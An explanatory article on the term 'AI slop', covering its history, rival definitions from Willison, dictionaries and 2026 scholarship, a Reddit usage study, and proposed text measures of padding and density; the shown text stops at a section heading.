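# AI slop: how low-quality generated content is identified and separated from acceptable synthetic content

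## What "slop" means

Slop, or AI slop, is low-quality digital content made with generative AI, usually in bulk. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. The word is an insult, and people who use it agree more easily on typical cases than on where it stops applying. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a report on a meeting of researchers, journalists and technology company staff at Columbia University, found no consensus definition.

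In a well-known text example from May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed an AI-generated summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. The newspaper's owner had licensed the section from another company, and nobody on its staff reviewed it. The best-known image example is "Shrimp Jesus", a family of pictures blending Jesus with shrimp that spread across Facebook in 2024. According to Weedon and colleagues, spam networks made many of these posts to attract engagement and later steered users to scam sites or pages full of advertisements. Some slop is popular, and some is pleasant to look at. Smithsonian magazine's *Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year for 2025 Is Slop* (2025) gives the video example of a TikTok clip of bunnies jumping on a trampoline, which it also calls "adorable".

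### Origin of the word

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and food waste in the 1800s, and later came to mean anything of little value. It has been used for bad reading matter since at least 1897. A commenter on *Ask LLOG*, a 2026 discussion on the linguistics blog Language Log, found a complaint about Americans "reading slop" in a book review from that year.

Read's *What is "slop," exactly?* traces the internet slang to the forum 4chan, where an antisemitic compound coined in 2016 became a common name for cheap processed food. The shorter word, which then had nothing to do with AI, spread as a label for low-effort online content that barely entertains its viewers. People still use it as a suffix for human work that feels interchangeable, as in "fantasyslop" for formulaic fantasy novels.

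References to AI slop go back to at least 2022, according to Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*. *Word: Slop* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, collects early dated examples, including a *Rolling Stone* article from January 2024 that mentioned "AI-generated slop" in passing. It also includes the 6 May 2024 post that made the word popular, in which the poet and technologist "deepfates" predicted that "slop" would enter the dictionary as the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison took up the idea in a widely cited blog post. Willison (2024) hoped the word would have the same practical effect as "spam". Before that term existed, it was not clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour.

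The *New York Times* ran an article about the word that June. The linguist its reporter consulted describes the effect in *the linguistic observer effect* (2024). Before publication, a search for "AI slop" found a few thousand hits, mostly from anonymous 4chan users and people in the technology business. Within two weeks of the article, the word had appeared in the *Washington Post*, and other outlets followed. The linguist attributes the word's rapid spread to the *Times*. The timing fits, but the amount of AI content was also growing in those months and might have spread the word anyway.

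Oxford's dictionary makers shortlisted "slop" as word of the year for 2024 but chose "brain rot". Australia's Macquarie Dictionary announced "AI slop" as its word for 2025 on 25 November, according to Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026). *The Economist* then chose "slop", explaining that the release of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had filled social media feeds with AI-generated clips (quoted in Language Log's *Slop*, 2025). Merriam-Webster also chose "slop" in mid-December. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that the American Dialect Society made the same choice in January 2026, with more than three hundred people taking part in the deliberations and vote. The society had considered "AI slop" a year earlier, but said that by 2025 "slop" could stand on its own, with the AI context often understood.

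### Two definitions that come apart

*Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, May 2024) applies the word to material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison wrote that not all AI content is slop, just as not all promotion is spam, but called it rude to share unreviewed AI content. Willison's example of slop was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity, as a tourist attraction. Willison's running collection of notes, *40 posts tagged "slop"*, opens with a shorter definition of slop as AI content that is both "unrequested and unreviewed".

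Merriam-Webster defines *slop* as "digital content of low quality" produced with AI, "usually in quantity". The definition does not depend on whether anyone asked for the content or checked it.

The two definitions agree about the reading list in the *Sun-Times* and most of the examples that people pass around, but they disagree about plenty of ordinary cases. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for fifty practice essays and gets fifty bad ones. Merriam-Webster's definition covers them because they are low-quality AI content in quantity, but Willison's does not, because the student requested them. If an employee generates an accurate, clear summary of a meeting and sends it, without reading it, to a dozen colleagues who never wanted one, the summary is slop by Willison's definition but not by Merriam-Webster's.

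Readers can judge the quality of a page by reading it, but they can seldom tell whether a person reviewed it before publication. Willison's definition therefore works best as a rule for people who publish, and Willison uses it that way, with "don't publish slop" as a personal baseline. Merriam-Webster's definition is easier for readers to apply to finished content, provided that they can agree on what low quality is.

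Willison has also applied the word more broadly than the short definition does. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, to test whether the comments could change people's minds. They did not tell the forum. One comment included an invented family history of immigration to support its argument. Willison called the project "grade A slop" because the comments were unrequested and undisclosed, though he noted that the researchers had reviewed them before posting. His objection was to deception, which neither definition mentions.

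Other dictionaries combine the conditions differently. Macquarie Dictionary (2025) includes both low quality and Willison's condition that the user did not request the content. The Oxford shortlist definition, reproduced in Willison (2024), includes "indiscriminate or intrusive" sharing. The Cambridge Dictionary's entry, as reported in The Bookseller's *Cambridge Dictionary adds new definition for slop*, covers very low-quality internet content, "especially" when AI created it, so it also includes content made by people.

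| Definition | Is AI necessary? | Is low quality necessary? | Must it be unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Yes | No, but nobody has reviewed it | Yes |
| Merriam-Webster, digital sense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Macquarie Dictionary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oxford shortlist, 2024 | Yes | Yes, or inauthentic or inaccurate | Roughly: the sharing is indiscriminate or intrusive |
| Cambridge Dictionary | No | Yes | No |

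Everyday use is looser than any of these. Some people now apply the word to all AI output, which Scientific American calls a mistake because it dismisses the minority of work worth keeping. Others apply it to things made without AI, such as look-alike crossover vehicles, which Read has called "carslop." Scholars have proposed tighter definitions, but popular use keeps broadening in both of these ways.

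### Spam, misinformation and deepfakes

Slop overlaps with spam, misinformation and deepfakes, three older categories defined by different criteria. Spam is unwanted bulk messaging, usually promotional, and it predates generative AI by decades. Willison suggested "slom" for AI-generated spam, where slop and spam overlap. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not AI made it. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened. A scammer who clones an executive's voice for one careful phone call has made a deepfake, but hardly slop. Mass-produced videos of talking cats are slop even though they don't deceive anyone about a real person.

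Mantzarlis (2025) tried to sort these overlaps in *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop*, written for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Mantzarlis worried that the term "AI slop" might change as "fake news" did, from a name for invented stories posted for profit to a catch-all that politicians used against the press. Mantzarlis argues that most slop is not misinformation because it typically does not present itself as genuine.

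The taxonomy that Weedon and colleagues set out has two axes, form and purpose. Slop that is expressive in form is openly artificial; its creator often labels it, and most of the audience knows that it depicts a wish or a fantasy. Deceptive slop carries no deliberate sign of its origin. It may be easy to debunk on a second look but still convince someone scrolling quickly. The purpose of slop is either social and political (to argue for a position or change minds) or economic (to make money, directly or through advertising and subscriptions).

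Combining the two axes gives four types, illustrated here with invented examples. A picture of a senator as a winged superhero is expressive and political. A fake photograph of a crying flood victim, posted to discredit a government's relief effort, is deceptive and political. The talking-cat channel is expressive and economic if it exists to earn advertising revenue. A fake picture of a handmade toy, posted by a shop that has no such toy, is deceptive and economic. Slop overlaps with misinformation and deepfakes mostly in the deceptive types, and with spam mainly in the economic types.

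Separating the types helps a platform choose a response, since a label that would add little to the superhero might matter a great deal for the flood victim. But Weedon and colleagues note that intent is hard to judge at scale and that the scheme leaves out creative and countercultural uses. The scheme also depends on somebody having already decided what is slop, because neither axis measures quality. A witty, well-made AI cartoon that earns advertising money would be expressive and economic too.

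### Authorship and quality are separate questions

Content can be classified by authorship, meaning whether a person or a model made it, and by quality. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives four cases: poor AI content, good AI content, poor human content and good human content. Only the first is slop in the usual sense. Real content is messier, since a person may write a draft that a model then rewrites, and quality comes in degrees. The four cases are still enough to show where someone arguing about slop has confused authorship with quality.

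Poor human content is common and has a long history. Scientific American describes Grub Street, the London district where badly paid writers of the early 1700s turned out whatever sold. Samuel Johnson, who earned his early living in that trade, defined "grubstreet" in his 1755 dictionary as a word for inferior work. Before language models wrote low-effort e-books, librarians called such books "vendor slurry". AI content can also be good, and museums have displayed some human-guided AI works.

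Features of slop also appear in individual passages of human writing. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib et al., 2025) includes a human-written news article annotated for both features of slop and signs of human writing. The slop labels include verbosity, vagueness and repetition, and at least one passage carries both kinds of label. A single article cannot show how common this is.

### Precision, recall and false positives

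Confusing the two questions leads to errors, which can be measured with tools from the study of classifiers (procedures that sort items into groups). Suppose an editor wants to find the poor pages on a website. A *false positive* is a page the editor flags although nothing is wrong with it. *Precision* is the share of flagged pages that really are poor, and *recall* is the share of all the poor pages that the editor flags. Raising one often lowers the other. An editor who flags only the ten worst pages on a large site may have perfect precision but very low recall. Flagging every page would make recall perfect but precision poor.

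A hypothetical site has 1,000 pages. AI made 400 of them, and 150 of those are slop. People wrote the other 600, and 50 of those are equally poor.

| | Poor | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Human-made | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The site's owner buys an AI detector, software that estimates whether a model produced a piece of content. Let this one be perfect, which no real detector is. It flags all 400 AI-made pages and no others. If the owner treats every flagged page as a poor page, the results are:

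- Precision = 150 / 400 = 37.5%
- Recall = 150 / 200 = 75%

The owner would remove 250 good pages and leave 50 bad ones. All these errors come from using authorship as a stand-in for quality. The detector identified authorship correctly every time, so a better one would not help.

Authorship is of some use as a clue here. The detector's precision of 37.5% is nearly double the 20% that flagging pages at random would give, since 20% of the site's pages are poor. How useful authorship is depends on how many of the AI-made pages are slop. If 300 of the 400 were slop, and nothing else changed, the same detector would have a precision of 75% and a recall of about 86%. It also depends on what the site's owner wants to find. If the owner wanted to find only AI slop, and not poor human pages, recall on the original site would be 100%. Precision would still be 37.5%, because the detector would flag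 the same 250 good pages.

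## Where definitions draw the line

Unlike the owner of the hypothetical website, who knew from the start which pages were poor, anyone who sorts real content needs a definition first. Scholars who proposed definitions in 2026 disagree about what to measure. One group looks for features in the content, another considers the burden it places on recipients, and a third starts from social media users' complaints. Each approach accepts different synthetic content.

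### A family of features

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, do not expect anyone to find a formal boundary between slop and other content. They treat slop as a family resemblance category, a group whose members have overlapping similarities although no single feature need belong to all of them. Games are the usual example, since chess, football and solitaire are all games but are hard to cover with one definition. Typical slop, in their account, has three features:

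- Superficial competence: the content has a polish that would take real skill to achieve without AI, but it lacks "underlying substance, craft, or communicative intent". Their examples are workplace memos with good grammar and the photorealistic Shrimp Jesus.
- Asymmetric effort: a simple prompt replaces most of the work that a person would need to make the same thing without AI. Some effort may remain, such as trying several prompts to get a particular effect.
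- Mass producibility: the content belongs to a digital system of production and distribution that can reach a mass audience. The creator may still intend an individual item for one person.

Kommers and colleagues use "asymmetric effort" in an unusual sense, to compare making something with AI to making it without AI. Other critics have in mind content that takes far less effort to make than to read, check or correct. The difference matters because saving effort is normally a good thing. A spreadsheet, for example, saves its user a lot of arithmetic without burdening anyone else. MINT Lab's *AI Slop*, a literature review on definitions, makes the same point about efficiency and adds that outsiders can't easily tell how much effort went into a piece of content.

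Slop also varies along three dimensions. Instrumental utility is how far someone made it for a particular purpose. Personalization is how closely it imitates a specific person's voice or likeness, and surrealism is how much it exaggerates familiar material, sometimes until it is ludicrous. A generated status report has a clear purpose and no surrealism, while a soap opera about cats may be very surreal and have no clear purpose. Both can be slop, so these dimensions do not separate slop from acceptable synthetic content.

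Kommers and colleagues do not think slop is always unacceptable, and one of their arguments is economic. Many people would enjoy something too specialised for anyone to make at a profit. Economists use the term "optimum product diversity" for the balance between what such variety is worth to consumers and what it costs to produce. When AI cuts the cost to almost nothing, content for tiny audiences becomes worth making. TechnoLlama's blog post *Why AI slop is taking over the world* makes the related point that most people mostly want background, mood and something to scroll past.

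The economic argument helps explain why slop spreads, but it does not show that slop does good. Kommers and colleagues' examples of people who find slop useful also include employees who generate banal deliverables and dictators who generate propaganda.

Kommers and colleagues also think critics of slop could be repeating a mistake that the critic Clement Greenberg made about kitsch, meaning cheap and formulaic commercial art. In 1939 Greenberg attacked kitsch as a parasite on serious culture. His targets included Tin Pan Alley songs, now called the Great American Songbook, and the illustrator Norman Rockwell, who now has a museum. Kommers and colleagues argue that people can use slop to express feelings and identity. For example, a generated picture of oneself walking on the moon might be a good metaphor for a state of mind.

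### The reply: whose demand, and at whose cost?

Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, agree that slop deserves study but reject both arguments. Their June reply begins with an example they consider central to the economic argument. Many children would enjoy a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear. The joke only works with their own father, and without AI, somebody would have to persuade him to dance.

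According to Nishal and colleagues, the example of a video made for one child does not fit the definition it supports. The video is not mass-produced for a mass audience. It also does not lack communicative intent, because the child has a definite joke to tell. Finally, the child's private amusement is a social function only if social value is just the sum of individual satisfactions.

The complaints about mass production and intent depend on reading the three features as requirements. In a family resemblance category, an item can lack one of them and still belong, and Kommers and colleagues allow for personalized items that could be mass-produced. But if the category is loose enough to include a private video with a clear joke, it is hard to think of a casual AI video it would exclude. The complaint about social value is more damaging because it holds however loosely one reads the definition.

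Nishal and colleagues reply that if critics' past mistakes about kitsch were a reason to expect slop's rehabilitation, they would also be a reason to expect the rehabilitation of email spam and clickbait. They think kitsch recovered its reputation for reasons that don't apply to slop: it borrowed from recognised artistic standards, it circulated as shared objects that people could discuss, and audiences engaged with it for a long time. Fan fiction has similar advantages, with its genre conventions and communities of readers who exchange feedback, whereas a video personalized for one viewer gives nobody else anything to discuss.

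That contrast works for the dancing father but less well for memes. Italian Brainrot, which spread on TikTok in early 2025, consists of absurd characters such as Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. According to Weedon and colleagues, each character has a mock-Italian name and an AI voice narrating, and people remixed and reposted them as a crowdsourced parody of slop. The characters are shared objects with their own conventions, although nobody yet knows whether they will last.

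Nishal and colleagues also question the claim that people want more content than humans can supply. Platforms design their products to keep people watching, so they may have created some of the demand themselves. Neither paper measures how much. The reply calls for interviews and surveys to find out why people watch or avoid slop.

Cost is the other disputed premise. Generating a video takes the person who writes the prompt almost no money or effort, but it uses energy, and the father in the example never agreed to appear. Large amounts of such content might also manipulate political opinion, even if no single item changes anyone's mind. Generative AI in general raises these problems, but Nishal and colleagues argue that they matter more for slop because of its quantity, which they describe as "a difference in degree becoming a difference in kind".

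Two of the original authors, So and Long, have since moved away from classifying individual items. *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) uses "SLOP" in capitals for a social condition in which AI content has become so common, and so competent on the surface, that people can no longer rely on the signs they once used to judge quality and credibility. Whether an item is harmful or valuable then depends on who made it, who engages with it and why. Software that inspects only the item would miss most of this context.

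### A test of burden instead of quality

Silbey and Hartzog, in *AI Slop*, a draft from September 2026, want a definition that policymakers can use. Both are law professors at Boston University. They define slop as the output of a probabilistic automated system, a category that includes language models and image generators, when it combines three components:

- Negligible exertion: the sender put little thought, revision or judgment into the output.
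- Asymmetrical imposition: the recipients make up for it by rereading, filling gaps and correcting errors that the sender did not look for.
- Domain degradation: at scale and over time, the output tends to erode the practices of the field where it lands, such as research or creative work.

Silbey and Hartzog's list does not include low quality. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company that republished a detailed account of their draft paper, a definition based on quality covers every clumsy first draft but misses a polished report that nobody takes responsibility for. Silbey and Hartzog's definition includes such a report and excludes the clumsy first drafts.

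They also exclude useful automation from slop. Their examples are AI-generated earthquake alerts and low-stakes live translation. Both take almost no effort to produce, and recipients deal with the consequences of any mistakes. But neither harms its field, and both give people information they could not produce for themselves.

All three components are matters of degree, so Silbey and Hartzog call output more or less sloppy instead of sorting it into two groups. Their treatment of the earthquake alert is consistent with multiplying the components, but not with simply averaging them. Suppose someone scores an alert from 0 to 1 on each component and gives it 0.9 for negligible exertion, 0.6 for imposition and 0 for degradation. The average is 0.5, which would make the alert moderately sloppy. The product is 0, so the alert would not be slop, and the same holds for any output with a zero on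 one component.

Much of the distinction between slop and acceptable content therefore depends on domain degradation, which is the hardest component to observe. A recipient can tell that a report wasted an afternoon, but not whether thousands of similar reports are harming a profession. HaystackID notes that the journal *Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the corresponding period two years earlier. It also cites a public database that, by early September 2026, listed 2,022 court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Both figures suggest a heavier load on editors and judges. They do not show that published research or judicial decisions have become worse, and the journal's editors allow that higher productivity might explain part of the increase in submissions.

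A definition based on effort needs a threshold too. In *The unwritten and the unread*, law professor Sag asks how much work, and what kind, an author should do before asking other people to read something. Sag read roughly 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year. Only one seemed to be pure slop, but many others had what looked like signs of AI drafting. Most of the hard decisions would concern that larger group, and a scale from less to more sloppy provides no cutoff for when to stop reading.

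The test also conflicts somewhat with the reason given for it. The abstract recommends the concept partly because it separates "harmful, inferior AI output from meaningful human authorship". That contrast reintroduces quality, which the three components leave out, and again conflates it with authorship.

### What Reddit users call slop

Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, looked at how ordinary users apply the word. They collected 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all containing "AI slop" or a spelling variant, from January 2023 to early October 2025. Li read the material without a fixed list of categories, labelled the ideas in it and grouped the labels into themes. Banks then reviewed the grouping, and the two revised it together. They found four themes:

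| Theme | Count | What users described |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional defects | 305 | Flaws in the content itself or in how it came about |
| Algorithmic overreach | 110 | Platforms that keep pushing slop into people's feeds |
| User resistance | 103 | Blaming those responsible, blocking, reporting or leaving |
| Entertainment outcomes | 80 | Enjoyment, or nostalgia for an earlier internet |

The counts add up to 598 because one post could express several themes.

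Visual defects were the most common, with a count of 108. Users pointed out merged body parts, distorted faces, cats with human bodies and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Another 63 defects concerned narrative. Characters instantly became rich, changed location without explanation or came back from the dead. Some users called this "slop logic". Another 39 concerned false or misleading content, such as invented celebrity deaths.

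There were 92 moral objections, many of them about cruelty to animals. A cruel video can be well made, so some users evidently applied "slop" to content that offended them as well as to badly made content.

In 35 cases the defect was that AI had made the content. Some users objected to an AI picture even though they agreed with its message about accepting transgender children, and one wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another conceded that the videos in Elsagate, a scandal over disturbing YouTube content for children, had more "artistry and effort" than AI slop. Li and Banks conclude that for these users AI authorship was enough to make content slop, whatever it looked like.

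Enjoyment had a count of 68, nearly twice as many. One user admired a clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop", treating slop as a genre that can be done well. Others treated the word as a criticism and denied that videos they liked were slop at all. Some creators also rejected the label for work that combined AI material with a lot of their own labour.

From these themes, Li and Banks derive a working definition of visual slop: "audience-contested, AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". Platform logics are the incentives and ranking systems that reward frequent posting and engagement. Contestation includes enjoyment as well as hostility, so a popular video can still qualify. One difficulty is that the defects include AI origin, which again makes authorship a proxy for quality. An otherwise flawless picture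 could count as defective because a model made it.

The sample also limits what the counts can show, because Li and Banks searched for people who used the phrase "AI slop" and would have missed anyone who enjoys AI videos without calling them that. Forums such as r/aifails and r/FacebookAIslop attract people looking for bad examples, which probably raises the share of visual defects. Only one person did the initial coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Li and Banks expect complaints about distorted images and broken plots to fade as the tools improve.

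### Four test cases

Four cases illustrate the disagreements. In the first, an automated system detects shaking and sends a generated warning to people's phones. In the second, a consultant has a model write a polished report and forwards it to a client without reading it. In the third, a content farm, a site that publishes cheap articles in bulk for advertising revenue, pays a person to write a thin article about houseplants. In the fourth, viewers enjoy an absurd AI video.

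| Is it slop? | Kommers and colleagues | Silbey and Hartzog | Li and Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic earthquake alert | No, it has substance | No, it does not degrade its field | No, it has no evident defect |
| Polished report nobody checked | Yes if it is hollow, otherwise unclear | Yes | Probably not, since no platform spreads it |
| Human-written content-farm article | No, AI did not make it | No, AI did not make it | No, AI did not make it |
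| Absurd AI video its viewers enjoy | Yes, but it may have value | Depends on whom it burdens | Yes, if it has defects and audiences disagree about it |

Silbey and Hartzog themselves discuss earthquake alerts, while most of the other verdicts come from applying a definition's wording to a new case. The alerts are acceptable under all three definitions, at least while they are reliable. For Silbey and Hartzog, occasional false alarms would not make them slop, but frequent ones might, because people would start to ignore the warnings.

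*AI Slop Is Coming for the Workplace* (Thorbecke, 2025) describes a real case close to the unchecked report, a Deloitte Australia report that cost the Australian government A$440,000. It contained apparent AI errors, and the firm agreed to refund part of the money. According to an Australian senator, the report misquoted a judge and cited references that do not exist. If every reference in such a report had been real, the client would still have had to check them, so the burden that Silbey and Hartzog describe would remain. Kommers and colleagues would have less reason to call the report slop, since it might have had real substance. Willison's short definition would exclude it whether or not the references were real, because the client asked for a report.

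Definitions built around social media are hard to apply to office documents. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but that the recipient has to repair. Weedon and colleagues list it as an example of slop in one diagram, but elsewhere they place it outside their main scope because no algorithm spreads it.

The human-written article exposes a weakness that all three definitions share. If the content farm replaced its writer with a model that happened to produce exactly the same article about houseplants, the verdict could change from "no" to "yes". The switch would not make the article any worse, though it would let the farm publish thousands of articles for the price of one, which is the best defence of the AI condition. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition would treat both versions alike.

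The definitions disagree most about videos that people enjoy. Li and Banks begin with a melodrama in which a poor cat leaves her partner for a rich white cat. A luxury car scene includes an oddly rendered third leg, and the video had 186.5 million views. A viewer who laughs at it is not obviously burdened, but the same platform may push similar clips to people who dislike them. Some users in the study had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still saw slop. Under Silbey and Hartzog's proposed test, whether the video counts as slop could therefore depend on how a platform distributes it as well as on how someone made it.

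### Does the word combine too many things?

The cat melodrama and the consultant's report have little in common, which is one reason to doubt that a single word should cover both. Belshaw's *The term "AI slop" is sloppy* quotes an objection to the term by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who would abandon it.

Horta Ribeiro finds that each of the three features of slop in *Why Slop Matters* also fits ordinary online video. Phone cameras, filters and automatic captions already let amateurs make competent-looking clips with little effort, and people do not usually call those clips slop. Someone who took a current language model back to 2019 could probably win writing awards with it, because readers had not yet grown tired of its style. Mass production also predates generative video. Channels were already playing a mechanical voice reading Reddit stories over footage of a phone game, and dozens of accounts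 were filming a hydraulic press crushing things. Horta Ribeiro would rather criticise the incentives behind such content than the technology.

The point about 2019 is sound, but many useful words have standards that change over time. A computer that was "fast" in 2019 would not be fast now. Changing standards cause more trouble in written rules. A platform that defined slop by distorted hands would have to rewrite its policy when image generators learned to draw hands correctly.

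Weedon and colleagues worry more about institutions acting on the term. If "slop" covers spam, political messaging, experimental art and things someone finds ugly, platforms may restrict a style or volume of posting when the harm comes from something else. The Star's *Everyone complains about 'AI slop,' but no one can define it* (2025) calls for a taxonomy that separates nuisances and entertainment from threats to social or political order.

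Mantzarlis sorts slop by form and purpose. Participants at the Columbia meeting drew a "slop funnel", which arranges AI content by harm and intent. The wide end holds creative and productive work. The next level is low-quality slop, including memes and generic political messages, whose harm, if any, is diffuse. Below that is intentionally harmful content such as election misinformation. The narrow end holds content made to exploit or injure people, including scams and nonconsensual sexual images. Platforms have a clear duty to act at the narrow end, and the participants wanted more research on the ambiguous material in between.

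Other participants objected that the funnel gives too little weight to harms outside social media feeds, such as the working hours employees lose to bad documents. Many of these harms are small and spread across a lot of people. A definition that leaves them out may cover only what platforms find easiest to measure.

Weedon and colleagues summarise another approach, the "7Vs": volume, velocity, variety, value, verification, visibility and virality. These headings are useful for describing large amounts of content, but they do not separate slop from the rest. For example, a popular human-made meme can score highly on velocity, visibility and virality.

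MINT Lab borrows a more practical method from the philosopher A. W. Eaton's work on pornography. Eaton separated three questions that people tend to answer together: which material is at issue, what harm it causes and how, and what anyone should do about it. People who call something "slop" answer all three at once, because they identify the content, condemn it and imply that somebody should remove it. Taking the questions separately leads to different remedies. If an unchecked report harms a client who relies on an invented reference, the remedy is to check references before sending the report. If cat videos annoy people who never wanted them, better control over recommendations would help more than a ban. People can still use the word as a general complaint, as long as nobody treats it as a sufficient reason for a particular rule.

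### Is slop just the latest bad mass culture?

Francesco D'Isa argues in The Philosophical Salon that most of what humans make has always been mediocre. Roman workshops turned out standard copies of Greek statues for villas and baths. Votive paintings in Europe and Latin America followed a template of danger, divine rescue and a handwritten note of thanks. Later, painters sold tourists near-identical views of Venice. D'Isa thinks critics of AI apply a double standard when they accept clichés as convention in human painting but call them corruption when a machine produces them.

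Scientific American adds examples of cheap production doing some good. Chapbooks and printed ballads, which sold for pennies after the printing press reached Britain, carried news and stories to people who could not afford books. By 1908 there were about 8,000 nickelodeons, five-cent cinemas that needed a constant supply of new films. Much of the output was rubbish, but it helped build the film industry. Low-budget studios later trained directors such as Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese. These examples show that poor mass culture can lead to something better, but not how often it does, because the junk that led to nothing better is easier to forget.

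The charge of a double standard fits the Reddit users who rejected pictures for their origin alone, but it is sometimes fair to ask about origin. MINT Lab suggests that a factual claim invites trust because somebody normally takes responsibility for it, and nobody takes responsibility for much AI output. That is a reason to treat an unreviewed medical article differently from one that a doctor checked, even if the wording is the same, but it is a much weaker reason to object to a souvenir or a joke about cats.

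The main reply to D'Isa is that AI content costs much less to produce. MINT Lab points out that Grub Street's writers and publishers had to pay for paper, typesetting and distribution, while another AI article costs almost nothing. AI content is also cheap to personalize and to adjust for engagement. Scientific American, though sympathetic to earlier mass culture, accepts that makers now pay close to zero while everyone else has to put attention into deciding what to believe.

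Lower writing costs make more articles profitable to publish. Suppose a thin article about houseplants will earn $2 from advertising. A publisher who must pay a writer $20 will not commission it, but if a model can write it for one cent, the publisher profits from it and from thousands more like it. These articles need not be worse than the hack writing of the 1700s, but previously nobody had a reason to publish them.

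Readers then have more to search through. If 10 good articles are among 100, someone who opens them in random order will read about 9 on average to find a good one. If the same 10 are among 10,000, they will read about 900. D'Isa describes art in any age as a matter of selection, and the good articles are still there to select, but finding one this way takes about a hundred times as much work.

In practice, readers rely on search engines, recommendations and trusted publishers, so the damage depends on how well those filters work. The argument about damage also concerns the total volume of content, which can't be judged from a single article. Weedon and colleagues note that people and platforms rarely know the full history of how an item was made, and may fall back on snap judgments. A platform judging an account that posts 50 videos a day can use evidence of scale more easily than a reader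 judging one page.

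## Padding, hedging and unsupported confidence

For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people to define slop and name its key characteristics. The group included six specialists in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language), five writers, and others from machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Eleven of the 19 had come across the term before.

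### The expert survey

Shaib and colleagues sorted the written answers under short labels, called codes, and merged the codes that overlapped. They ended up with seven:

| Code | The fault | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words carry little substance | 5 |
| Relevance | The content does not address the question or task | 9 |
| Factuality | Claims are false, invented or misleading | 7 |
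| Bias | The text is one-sided, or has no point of view where it needs one | 2 |
| Structure | The text repeats itself or follows a formula | 7 for repetition, 2 for formulas |
| Coherence | Sentences or arguments do not fit together | 6 |
| Tone | The style does not suit the reader or occasion | 5 for wordiness, 4 for unnatural language, 3 for tone itself, 1 for needlessly complex words |

An expert could raise several faults, so the counts under structure and tone cannot simply be added. Bias has an unusual meaning here. The experts who mentioned it mostly complained about missing opinions, as in a film review that gives the star rating and the budget but never says what the reviewer thought. Relevance covers accurate answers to the wrong question, such as listing the health benefits of running for someone who asked how to improve a marathon time.

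The counts reflect what came to mind when people wrote their own definitions, so someone who left out bias might still object to it. With only 19 people, the difference between seven mentions and five means little.

The faults that matter also depend on the kind of text. Professional copy-editors later applied the codes to news articles and to answers to search queries. For news articles, density, relevance, tone, coherence and bias helped predict which ones the editors called slop. For search answers, the best predictors were factuality and structure. These answers averaged about 55 words, so they had little room for padding, and one wrong fact could ruin them.

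Merging the codes hid some differences. Shaib and colleagues put vagueness under density and overconfidence under tone, noting that overconfidence can be related to factuality. But a short sentence can still be vague, and a polite one can express far too much certainty. Hedging, which means qualifying a claim with words such as "may", has no separate code.

### How to measure density

Padding is text that a writer could delete without losing anything the reader needs. Compare two invented sentences from a guide to houseplants:

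- "When it comes to caring for your fern, it is important to remember that watering plays a key role in its overall health and well-being."
- "Water the fern when the top two centimetres of soil are dry."

The second uses less than half as many words and tells the reader when to water. People can see the difference at once, but detecting it with software requires a countable proxy for substance.

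Shaib and colleagues use two. One relies on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about which will come next:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of one possible token, and the sum covers all of them. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Shaib and colleagues calculate the mean entropy for a whole text and how much the values vary around that mean.

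They treat a higher mean as a sign of lower density. In information theory, a higher mean usually indicates higher density, because predictable tokens add little information. Stock phrases should then lower the mean. Anyone who reuses the measure would need to check which direction fits their texts.

Unpredictable text can also lack substance. A string of random words is very hard to predict but means nothing, and an invented statistic can be as surprising as a real one.

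The other measure, propositional idea density, estimates the number of ideas per word. It counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusts the total for certain common word sequences, and divides by the number of words. Higher values are supposed to mean more information.

This measure can score praise higher than a specific fact. "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932" has seven words, but only the verb and the preposition count as ideas, and the date doesn't, so its unadjusted score is 0.29. "The bridge is truly iconic and remains deeply important" has nine words, seven of which count, so it scores 0.78. Even if each verb and the adjective it introduces count as one idea, the second sentence scores 0.56.

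A simpler proxy for density is the share of stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", since fewer of them might mean denser text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) applied this measure to two sets of scientific texts and found human writing denser in one and AI-assisted writing denser in the other.

Counting distinct factual claims per hundred words would come closer to measuring what readers mean by substance. But an answer to a question about marathons could still score well by being full of irrelevant facts about the race's history, so relevance would have to be judged separately. The count would also give a lower score to an answer with a worked example that adds no new claim but helps a beginner understand the previous one.

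### Useful and empty hedges

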